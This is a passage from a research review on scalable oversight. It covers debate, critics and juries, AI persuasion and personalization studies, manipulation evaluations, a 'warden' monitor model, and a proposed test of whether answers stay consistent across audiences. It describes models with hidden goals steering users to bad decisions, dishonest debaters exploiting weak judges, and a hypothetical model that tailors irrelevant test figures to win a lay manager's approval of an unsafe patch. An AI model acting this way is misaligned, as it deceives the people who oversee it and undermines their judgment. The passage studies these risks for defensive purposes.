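The better judges did far worse when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that they mostly accepted its opinion without checking it. Some of the difference may arise because critics tend to fail on harder questions. Julian Michael, who worked on the earlier debate experiments, objected in the comments that a critic that is free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent. The experiments don't show how these judges would cope with a critic trying to mislead them.

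A lay judge will often fail the second condition because they can't check objections. But a critic can sometimes turn a technical objection into a test that anyone can run. The critic in the patch example could tell the manager to rename a harmless text file "photo.jpg" and upload it to a test copy of the website. If the page accepts the file, the manager has seen the weakness without reading any code. Such tests are probably the most promising way for a critic to help a lay judge, although not every flaw has one.

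It's less clear how long the exchange should be. The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but a reply to the critic helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, perhaps because the critic could otherwise sway that judge so easily.

### Letting the advisers settle it

Perhaps weak judges shouldn't have to referee debates if they do it poorly. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used difficult exam questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, which the researchers call the crux, and could change their answers while doing so. A weaker model then gave the final answer. In the debate version, both models had to keep defending their original answers.

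Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this cooperation, 57.0% after reading each model's arguments separately, and 49.2% after debate. Debate was no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random, which would have been right half the time.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher when the advisers cooperated than when they debated, but stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself, while weaker ones find it easier to accept an agreed answer.

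The advisers ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. It seems to have accepted their answers with little judgment of its own. On average, the better adviser in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which adviser to trust could have skipped the discussion and done slightly better.

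This approach makes sense when the advisers are honest and one of them is mistaken. Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the advisers are mostly honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer. That assumption excludes most of what a manager worried about misleading advice needs to guard against. If two models had both learned that test figures win approval, they could quickly agree on version C.

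### Adding more judges

Another option is to use several judges instead of one. In a 2026 paper on judge hacking in recursive debate, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk, as Carro and colleagues report. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* that debaters in a recursive debate break a complex problem into simpler ones. This should make each decision easier, but it could let a dishonest debater steer the dispute toward a question the judge tends to get wrong.

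A jury is harder to mislead when its judges have different weaknesses. Suppose a dishonest debater can choose from 100 misleading claims, and each judge would accept 30 of them. If all the judges have the same weaknesses, a jury of any size accepts the same 30 claims. If their weaknesses are unrelated, a majority of three judges would accept about 22 of the claims, and a majority of seven about 13.

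That is a real improvement, but 13 claims would still work, and a debater who knows the jury needs only one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that standard, the larger jury fails if the answer it finds most persuasive is among the 13. A debater who didn't know the jurors and picked a claim at random would succeed only about 13% of the time. Diversity therefore protects a jury best when debaters don't know who is on it.

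The evidence on human juries is modestly positive. Carro and colleagues grouped judges' answers and counted votes, giving more weight to confident judges. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterward, the best result in their experiment. Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting, since the same judges were individually right about 61% of the time after the debate. In the groups that discussed their answers, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

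Shared mistakes are a clearer problem for AI juries. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-model jury that could be drawn from five models, which graded answers as right or wrong. The best jury was correct 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same errors.

Carro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from expanding AI panels from three judges to seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help panels made of copies of one model. In those uniform panels, judges who held a correct minority answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held a wrong one gave it up only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, judges gave up correct minority answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. It isn't clear whether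 the mix of models or the mix of personas explains the difference between the two kinds of panel.

These juries varied in beliefs and models, but not in expertise. A jury of two managers and one engineer could approve version C by two votes to one, even though the engineer had the expertise to reject it. Giving more weight to confident judges would help only if the engineer was more confident than the managers. If the jurors discussed the patch first, the engineer might persuade the managers or give in to them. The developer could instead let any juror who names a specific flaw block the patch until someone has checked for that flaw. This would let a single expert hold up a flawed patch, but it would also delay good patches whenever a juror was mistaken.

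## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

A model that knows its judge can choose arguments the judge will accept, but this helps only if different people are persuaded by different arguments. If one argument works on nearly everyone, a model that knows nothing about its judge can be just as convincing. How persuasive a model is and how much it gains from knowing its judge are therefore separate questions.

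### How persuasive models are

Early language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of models up to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and found almost no average difference (g = 0.02).

Newer models do much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discuss it by text with a model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a non-political chat.

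| Persuader | Shift toward the persuader's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the model increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

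The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. A model can write a lot without information about its reader, so hiding a judge's identity would probably leave most of this advantage intact.

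The models' effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the next five to ten months. That decline would do little to protect the manager in the patch example, because the model has to persuade the manager only until the manager clicks "approve".

### What a profile adds

The best-known evidence that personal data aids persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing participants' agreement than a human without it.

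That figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The paper originally reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later found a calculation error. According to their *Author Correction*, the data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The study is therefore compatible with the data having no effect and with it doubling the odds.

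Other early results were mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no such gain from tailoring 200-word GPT-4 messages on four political issues. Generic messages moved readers by 6.20 points, messages tailored to the reader's real traits by 4.83, and messages tailored to false traits by 3.12. The gap between generic and accurately tailored messages was not significant, and giving GPT-4 more traits didn't help. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that they had not shown personalization to be ineffective, since they had tried only one model and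 one way of prompting it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the largest test, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people talk with 19 models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, which are more useful to a persuader than age or gender. The researchers also trained models on personal data, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each participant. Across these methods, personal information added an average of 0.43 points, and never more than 1 point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible achieved 8.34 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence added 2.29.

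Results for donations were less consistent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short posts from cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were personalized to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person. In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, each personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for each generic post.

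The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but replaced the human posts with new ones by people writing for readers like themselves, so better tailoring by the AI can't explain the new result. Readers also found GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The human writers may have produced most of the gain from personalization, but the experiment can't establish this because the effect of personalization didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts.

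A model could also tailor its arguments to a reader's bodily reactions. For *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils. Before participants knew the model received these measurements, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Over the whole study, participants shifted 0.57 points further toward the model's position when it had the measurements.

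These are large effects for a very small study, and the measurements may not have caused them. When the model received measurements, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and the researchers removed the measurements and instructions together. With both, the model also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more certain. A fairer test would keep the instructions and give the model heartbeat data from a different person.

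### What could explain the differences

Message length fits the pattern fairly well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences per stage of the debate, Wei and colleagues limited replies to two sentences, and Caffier and colleagues allowed 280 characters. When a model has room for only one argument, information about the reader could help it choose a good one. This matters less in a 300-word message, which can include several arguments, one of which the reader may find convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the first donation experiment used equally short posts and found no gain from tailoring.

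A strong generic message also leaves less room for improvement. On sanctions against China, Hackenburg and Margetts's generic message moved readers 11.94 points, while the tailored ones moved them only 7.29. GPT-4 may have replaced a good argument with a weaker one that seemed to suit the reader. The researchers also suggest it may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

Tailoring can backfire if the profile is wrong. In the second donation experiment, GPT-4.5's posts scored 4.55 for persuasiveness when they were tailored to a different kind of reader, about 0.4 points below its generic posts. These profiles were much further off than an ordinary guess would be. For example, a young, left-wing, nonreligious woman might get a post written for an older, right-wing, religious man. Still, a model that often misjudges its readers might persuade more of them with a generic message.

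A model without a profile of its reader still learns about them during a conversation. If someone objects to the cost of a policy, the model can respond about cost. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from this kind of tailoring, which a comparison between models with and without profiles can't detect. However, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customized messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

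### Does knowledge protect a reader?

Most of these profiles described who people were or what they thought rather than what they could check, so the results are only indirect evidence about messages like version C, which includes test figures.

The closest test is in *LLM Wardens*, by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026). A model with a hidden goal tried to steer 120 people toward a bad decision, such as hiring the weaker of two candidates or giving a coding assistant access to their whole home directory. In some conversations, the model received the person's personality scores and their answers to questions about programming, investing and chatbots.

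The knowledge profile didn't significantly help the model in any of the four scenarios. The model's success rate changed by −0.2 percentage points for file access, +3.7 for an investment, −18.8 for hiring and +20.1 for a choice of business strategy. But each scenario had only about 60 conversations with a manipulative model, roughly half of them personalized, so even a 20-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an overwhelming advantage from a knowledge profile, but it could have missed a substantial one.

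Knowledge of an issue may protect people somewhat, even if models don't exploit a lack of it. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models outdid human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among people who knew more. The difference was significant but small, and it reflects the models' lead over human persuaders, not their total effect. Formal education seems to matter even less. Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant difference in how well tailored messages worked on people with different levels of education.

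Knowing about a policy issue is also different from having the professional expertise to check a claim. None of these experiments compared specialists with lay people on a question in the specialists' field. The debaters and canvassers had professional skills in persuasion.

Most of the political experiments also use questions with no correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. A well-informed person whose opinion changes less might be resisting a bad argument or ignoring a good one. To find out whether expertise protects judges, researchers would need to measure how often experts and lay people accept false claims.

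### Persuading people of false claims

True claims seem to have little advantage over false ones in persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in their 2026 conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

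People can also keep trusting a system that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discuss some of them with an AI assistant, and then answer again. Some assistants argued for the right answer in every early conversation, and others argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

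The manager may never find out that the patch was unsafe. If nobody uploads a disguised file for a year, each week without an incident will look like evidence that the model was right.

Jones and colleagues found some signs of resistance. Assistants were more convincing when they argued for the truth, but only to people who were already very confident in their answers. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the strategy most closely linked to the assistants' success. However, the questions were deliberately confusing, and students in an earlier test got only 47% right. People might spot bad advice more easily in a familiar field.

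### Manipulative behavior and its effects

A model can persuade people without manipulating them, and its attempts at manipulation can fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured manipulative behavior separately from the model's effects on people. In the study, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India considered decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in another.

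Another model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses from the version the researchers told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version they didn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behavior on policy. On investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs more often. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict what happens in another.

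Counting tactics therefore predicts influence poorly. The list also omits the kind of tailoring in the patch example. Versions B and C use none of the eight tactics, so both would count as free of manipulation.

A model's behavior in one task is also a poor predictor of its behavior in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, including bargaining, sales and sorting email. It ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relationship. The model that ranked highest in debate ranked lowest in sales.

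With only six models, each of these correlations is unreliable. The settings also measured different things. The debate score was based on how far simulated jurors changed their minds, while the sales score counted misleading or false answers about a product. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the difference between behavior and effect that Akbulut and colleagues found.

The sales results are the most relevant to the patch. Models gave misleading or false answers mainly when the product was defective, and the size of the reward mattered much less. A developer who tested only descriptions of good patches could easily miss this behavior, which is another reason to use the wrong-answer test.

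### Warnings and watchers

A short warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

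This is a good result for a few sentences. But Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they couldn't test whether the warning made people more accurate. It may just have made them harder to convince of anything. A manager who read such a warning might reject version A as well as version C, because the warning doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

Telling people about one specific tactic may also reduce its influence less than their ratings suggest. After Wei and colleagues revealed that the model could read heart rates and pupils, participants rated it as less persuasive, but how far their opinions moved toward its side did not clearly change. The study was too small to settle this, and participants always learned about the sensing halfway through, so fatigue or practice could have affected the ratings.

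A second model, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a warden, can give more specific advice. It reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the user when it detects possible manipulation, but it can't block anything. Users made the decision the manipulative model was steering them toward in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios and by 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the drop was not statistically significant. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it monitored, which is encouraging for scalable oversight.

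The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, users made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. In hiring, for instance, the warden sometimes flagged a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common manipulative assistants are. If *s* is their share of all conversations, the warden prevents 35.0 × *s* bad decisions per 100 conversations and causes 8.6 × (1 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* is about 20%. Below that, the warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents, but the mistakes often aren't equally serious. Giving a malicious program access to private files is worse than refusing an honest one. Some of the apparent mistakes were also sensible, since users who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder typically offered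 to upload the specific files it needed.

A warden might still miss version C, because it reads only the conversation and would have to read the tests to discover that the figures are irrelevant.

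## How to measure whether an answer holds across audiences

Someone who reads only the manager's messages is unlikely to notice what is wrong with version C, the one with the test figures. Comparing it with the message the engineer received reveals the problem. Developers can make this comparison deliberately by asking a model the same question as two different readers. They can then check for audience-invariance, which means that the substance stays the same even if the wording changes.

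### Building the test

The developer starts by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the reader profile. For the patch, one prompt could begin "I manage this website and have never written code," and the other "I manage this website and wrote code for ten years." Both readers have the same job and face the same decision. A manager and a security engineer would be a worse pair. The engineer can repair the file check, while the manager can only approve or refuse the patch, so the model might have a good reason to tell them different things.

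Adding a prompt with no profile helps show which reader's answer has changed. Adding another with an irrelevant detail, such as "I manage this website and played the piano for ten years," shows how much any personal detail changes the answer. Such changes are a real risk, since Llama 3 8B's score on science questions fell by more than 20 points when the profile described a well-educated American.

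Next, the developer runs each prompt several times. Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. This variation is the noise floor, and a difference between the answers given to different readers matters only if it is larger. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, runs every input three times and reports how often all three verdicts agree. But that figure depends on the number of runs. If a model gives the same yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, all the verdicts will agree in 73% of cases with three runs, but in only 35% with ten. Comparing runs two at a time avoids this, because about 18% of pairs will differ however many runs there are.

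Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a way to check whether a changed prompt has any effect beyond this noise. They collect the same number of answers to the original prompt and the changed one. They then score how similar the original answers are to each other and how similar they are to the new ones, and measure how far the two sets of scores differ. Finally, they shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and repeat the measurement. If the change made no difference, the real grouping should look like a random one. The p-value is

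*p* = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)

The number of runs limits what this method can detect. With three runs per reader, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers evenly between the two readers, so *p* can hardly fall below 0.05 even if the readers get completely different answers. Five runs per reader give 252 ways, which is enough for *p* to fall well below 0.05. For 200 questions and two readers, five runs each means 2,000 answers.

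Rauba and colleagues point out that their test detects only differences that show up in the similarity score. A developer can replace that score with a more relevant measure, such as the number of missing caveats, and shuffle the answers in the same way.

To count caveats, the developer has to split the answers into single claims. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, mention an existing benchmark, FActScore, that does this to long answers in order to check each claim against outside sources. Here the purpose is to match the claims that two readers received. The engineer's message about the patch might contain four claims:

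- The page no longer crashes.
- The upload code checks a file's extension but not its contents.
- An attacker could upload a harmful program disguised as a photo.
- The patch deserves approval.

Version A contains all four in plainer words. Version B contains only the first and last. Version C contains the last one and adds two claims about tests that the engineer never received.

### Four comparisons

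The simplest comparison is between verdicts. For each question, the developer pairs the lay reader's answers with the expert reader's answers and counts how often the verdicts differ. The developer then does the same with pairs of answers to the same reader, averaged over both readers, and subtracts:

verdict excess = share of lay–expert pairs that differ − share of same-reader pairs that differ

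This excess can look deceptively small. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the expert 90% of the time and to the lay reader 70% of the time. Verdicts to different readers will differ in 34% of pairs, and verdicts to the same reader in 30% on average. The excess is only 4 percentage points, even though the chance of a "yes" is 20 points lower for the lay reader. For a yes-or-no question, the excess is always the square of the difference between the two chances (0.2² = 0.04), so it helps to report the difference in accuracy as well.

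The second comparison looks for contradictions among the matched claims:

contradiction rate = lay reader's claims that contradict the expert reader's / lay reader's claims on the same points

The developer again subtracts the rate found between reruns. Some contradictions are harmless, such as those caused by a simplification like "The page can no longer crash." An expert should mark which contradictions could change the decision, and the developer should report those separately.

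Missing caveats need a list to compare against. The developer can collect every caveat that appears in any run for any reader, and ask an expert to add others and mark the decisive ones. The expert shouldn't know which reader received which answer. Then

omission gap = share of decisive caveats missing for the lay reader − share missing for the expert reader

If the model mentions the disguised-file problem to the expert in 90% of runs and to the lay reader in 60%, the gap for that caveat is 30 percentage points. If it never mentions the problem to either, the gap is zero. The model is then consistent across audiences but still misleading, so the developer should report the percentage for each audience as well as the gap.

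The last comparison covers stated confidence, over the claims that both readers received:

confidence gap = average of (confidence stated to the lay reader − confidence stated to the expert reader)

If the answer written for an expert gives a patch a 70% chance of being safe and the one written for a lay reader gives it 95%, the gap is 25 points. Most answers use words such as "probably" instead of numbers, so the developer needs a fixed rule for converting them to percentages. If the answers for lay readers express too much confidence about half of the claims and too little about the rest, the gaps may cancel out and average zero. The developer can avoid this by averaging the sizes of the gaps without their signs, then subtracting the average size of the gaps between reruns of the same prompt.

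Versions B and C both have a verdict excess of zero, and neither contradicts anything the engineer read. Only the omission gap distinguishes them from version A. A developer who can make only one comparison besides verdicts should probably choose the omission gap.

### Why identical text is the wrong target

The test shouldn't require the same text for everyone. That would rule out version A, the honest explanation, because its wording differs from the engineer's version. It would also let a model send managers the engineer's version, which they can't understand. A model that chooses its words at random couldn't meet the requirement even for a single reader, because its wording would vary from one answer to the next.

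Comparing wording is also an unreliable way to compare meaning. Rauba and colleagues point out that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" recommend the same treatment in different words. Sentences with opposite meanings can be nearly identical, such as "The patch is safe" and "The patch is not safe," and a message can lose its only important warning while most of its text stays the same.

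Only the claims that bear on the reader's decision need to stay the same across audiences. Requiring every claim to match would be too strict, because an explanation full of technical details might obscure a warning.

### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a developer asks a model 200 yes-or-no questions with known answers, once for a lay reader and once for an expert, then repeats the prompts to measure how often its verdicts change by chance. The verdicts differ between readers on 22 questions (11%) and between reruns on 8 (4%), so the verdict excess, the difference between these rates, is 7 percentage points.

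With 200 questions, this estimate is rough. If the two percentages were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from about 2 to 12 points. The excess also doesn't show how many questions the reader affects. It would be the same if the verdict flipped every time on 14 questions or if the chance of a "yes" shifted by 50 points on 56 questions. More runs per question would distinguish these cases.

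The developer also needs to know whether one reader does worse. On a yes-or-no question, two different verdicts can't both be right. Suppose the lay reader got the wrong answer on 17 of the 22 questions and the expert reader on the other 5. The lay reader's accuracy is then 6 points lower (12 questions out of 200). If the profile made no difference, each disagreement would be as likely to go against one reader as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5, in either direction, is

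*p* = 2 × [C(22,17) + C(22,18) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 2 × 35,443 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.017

where C(22,17) is the number of ways to choose 17 questions out of 22. This is decent evidence that the model serves the lay reader worse, but it is a little fragile. With 16 questions instead of 17, *p* would be about 0.052. A developer who compared five lay profiles on four measures would also make 20 comparisons, and could expect one of them to fall below 0.05 by chance.

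If the split were an even 11 to 11, the answers would still depend on who was asking, but neither reader would be at a disadvantage. That would suggest that personal details disrupt the model's answers in general, rather than that the model gives lay people worse answers.

If the developer runs each prompt several times, each question should still count only once in this test, for instance by using its most common verdict. Counting every run separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

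### Does the tailoring help the judge?

These comparisons show whether the answer changes, but not whether the change is good for the reader. The judge accuracy test, one of the four working tests for telling explanation from manipulation, addresses this. It requires real judges to evaluate both right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model produces 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and lay judges read each with one of three kinds of explanation. The first is untailored. The second uses plain words and keeps the weak points, like version A. The third uses whatever the judge reading it tends to accept, like version C.

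| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untailored | 70 | 40 | 55% | 65% |
| Plain, with weak points | 85 | 35 | 60% | 75% |
| Whatever the judge accepts | 88 | 62 | 75% | 63% |

In these terms,

judge accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers

For the plain explanations, that is (85 + 65) / 200, or 75%. The third kind gets the most approval, so a developer who trained on approval would choose it, even though it leaves the judge less accurate than no tailoring.

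With so few answers, the drop in accuracy from 65% to 63% could easily be chance. The rise in accepted errors from 40 to 62 is much harder to explain by chance, so the two acceptance rates are more informative than the accuracy figure.

Equal numbers of right and wrong answers also matter because the judge's accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If the judge's acceptance rates stayed the same but the model was right 90% of the time, both kinds of tailoring would give the judge an accuracy of 83%. Above 90%, the third kind would give higher accuracy, even though the judge would still accept 62% of the model's errors instead of 35%. A test that used the model's ordinary mix of answers could therefore recommend the explanations that are worst for oversight.

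Errors the model made by itself are better test material than wrong answers it was told to defend, because it may defend those too badly to fool anyone, as in the New York University pilots. Each judge should also see each question only once, because someone who has read the plain explanation of a patch already knows its weakness before seeing the test figures.

### Asking experts about the lay version

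Experts can look for problems that lay judges can't see. In the swap test, experts read the explanation written for a lay reader and decide whether to accept the answer. Other experts decide after reading the expert version. For answers that are right,

swap loss = share accepted with the expert version − share accepted with the lay version

Suppose engineers accept 80 of 100 good patches after reading explanations written for engineers. If they accept 76 after reading plain explanations, the loss is 4 points, and the plain explanations seem to contain what an engineer needs. If they accept only 45 after reading the test figures given to a manager, the loss is 35 points, and the manager's approval depends on not knowing what the engineers know.

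Engineers might also reject a plain explanation just because it is short. To distinguish this from a real omission, the developer can show them the full evidence after they decide and ask whether anything left out would have changed their decision.

The swap test also has the opposite weakness. Experts fill gaps from their own knowledge, so a warning too vague for the manager could still pass. The developer still needs to ask lay readers what could go wrong.

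At $500 an hour, having an oncologist check 100 answers for ten minutes each would cost about $8,300. A sensible compromise is to run the cheaper comparisons on every answer and use experts only for questions where those comparisons show a difference, plus a random sample of the rest.

### What existing measures miss

Banyas and colleagues built the benchmark that comes closest to this test. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective, and repeated every request with 100 reader profiles. They used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists for different readers pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 would mean they matched exactly in direction. The average score was 0.8555, with Grok-4 highest at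 0.9137 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 0.6719.

A low score doesn't show whether an answer left something out or put it differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave simpler answers about border security to readers under 21, for example by comparing border documents to a library card. That lowers similarity, although it may be what a young reader needs. Qwen3-Max opened some answers on the same topic with facts about enforcement and others with the length of the border. The readers who got the enforcement opening were older on average (39 compared with 21). The choice of opening could change a reader's impression of the issue, but it lowers the score in the same way. In the patch example, version A might even score lower than a copy of the engineer's message without its warning.

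Asking for five facts also gives a model a lot of choice. There are hundreds of true facts about housing costs, and two readers who receive different ones haven't necessarily received different answers to a question. That may be partly why housing costs had the lowest average score of any topic (0.8208), while the US trade deficit, which a few statistics describe well, had the highest (0.9245).

Banyas and colleagues measured a noise floor by asking one question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same reader. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different readers were less similar than these repeated answers. That is more models than one would expect by chance if the models were independent. But they repeated only one topic for one reader, so the noise floor doesn't measure how much answers vary on the other 14 topics or for other readers.

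They also divided the number of named entities, such as organizations, that two answers shared by the total number that appeared in either. On this measure, only 14 of the 25 models varied more between readers than between reruns, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers conclude that models mostly change emphasis and keep a stable core of facts. That may be true, but caveats often contain no names, so a model could delete the warning about disguised files without changing this score.

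The researchers propose the average of 0.8555 as an industry benchmark. People can use it to compare models, but it doesn't establish how much variation is acceptable. If every model started leaving out caveats for lay readers, the average would fall, and so would the benchmark.

Another set of measures comes from research on personas that a model adopts itself, such as when a user tells it to answer as a biologist. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested five small open models with 41 such personas and 48 combinations of prompt formats and randomness settings. Their most useful measure for present purposes asks whether a model answers the same questions correctly each time. With two readers instead of 48 settings, it would be

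question instability = 1 − questions right for both readers / questions right for at least one reader

If the model in the 200-question example was right for both readers on 150 questions, its instability would be 1 − 150/172, or about 13%.

Comparing results question by question can reveal changes that average accuracy hides. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy differed by only 1.6 points on average between two settings, but of the questions it got right in at least one setting, it got 53% wrong in another. That figure is high partly because the model had to answer a question correctly in all 48 settings to be counted as consistent, so it isn't comparable with a figure for two readers.

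Borrowing these measures requires some care, because a persona and a reader profile have different purposes. A model may reasonably answer biology questions differently when it plays a biologist, but it has no such reason to change the facts when the reader is a biologist. The measures also apply only to multiple-choice answers, so they can't detect a missing caveat or a change in confidence.

### What can spoil the results

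#### Caricatured profiles

In their prototype, Banyas and colleagues used 14 contrasting characters, including an oil executive, a climate activist and a Pennsylvania coal miner. Such characters make differences easier to find but harder to explain, because they differ in politics, income and region as well as in what they know. The researchers later switched to synthetic profiles based on US census data. These are more realistic, but each contains more than 20 details, so it's still unclear which detail caused a difference between two readers.

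*Who's Asking?* found that when a profile doesn't fit the question, a model may refuse or claim ignorance for reasons that have little to do with the reader's expertise. The best profiles for this test describe someone who might plausibly ask the question, and they differ only in one sentence about that person's training.

Guerra-Solano and Li found that question format caused more instability than the setting that controls randomness, and that changing the format could change which persona came out best or worst. A developer should write each profile in several ways and distrust any result that depends on one of them.

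#### Graders that see too little

Comparing yes-or-no verdicts doesn't require a grader, but matching claims and finding missing caveats takes judgment. Developers will usually give that work to another model, whose weaknesses then affect the result.

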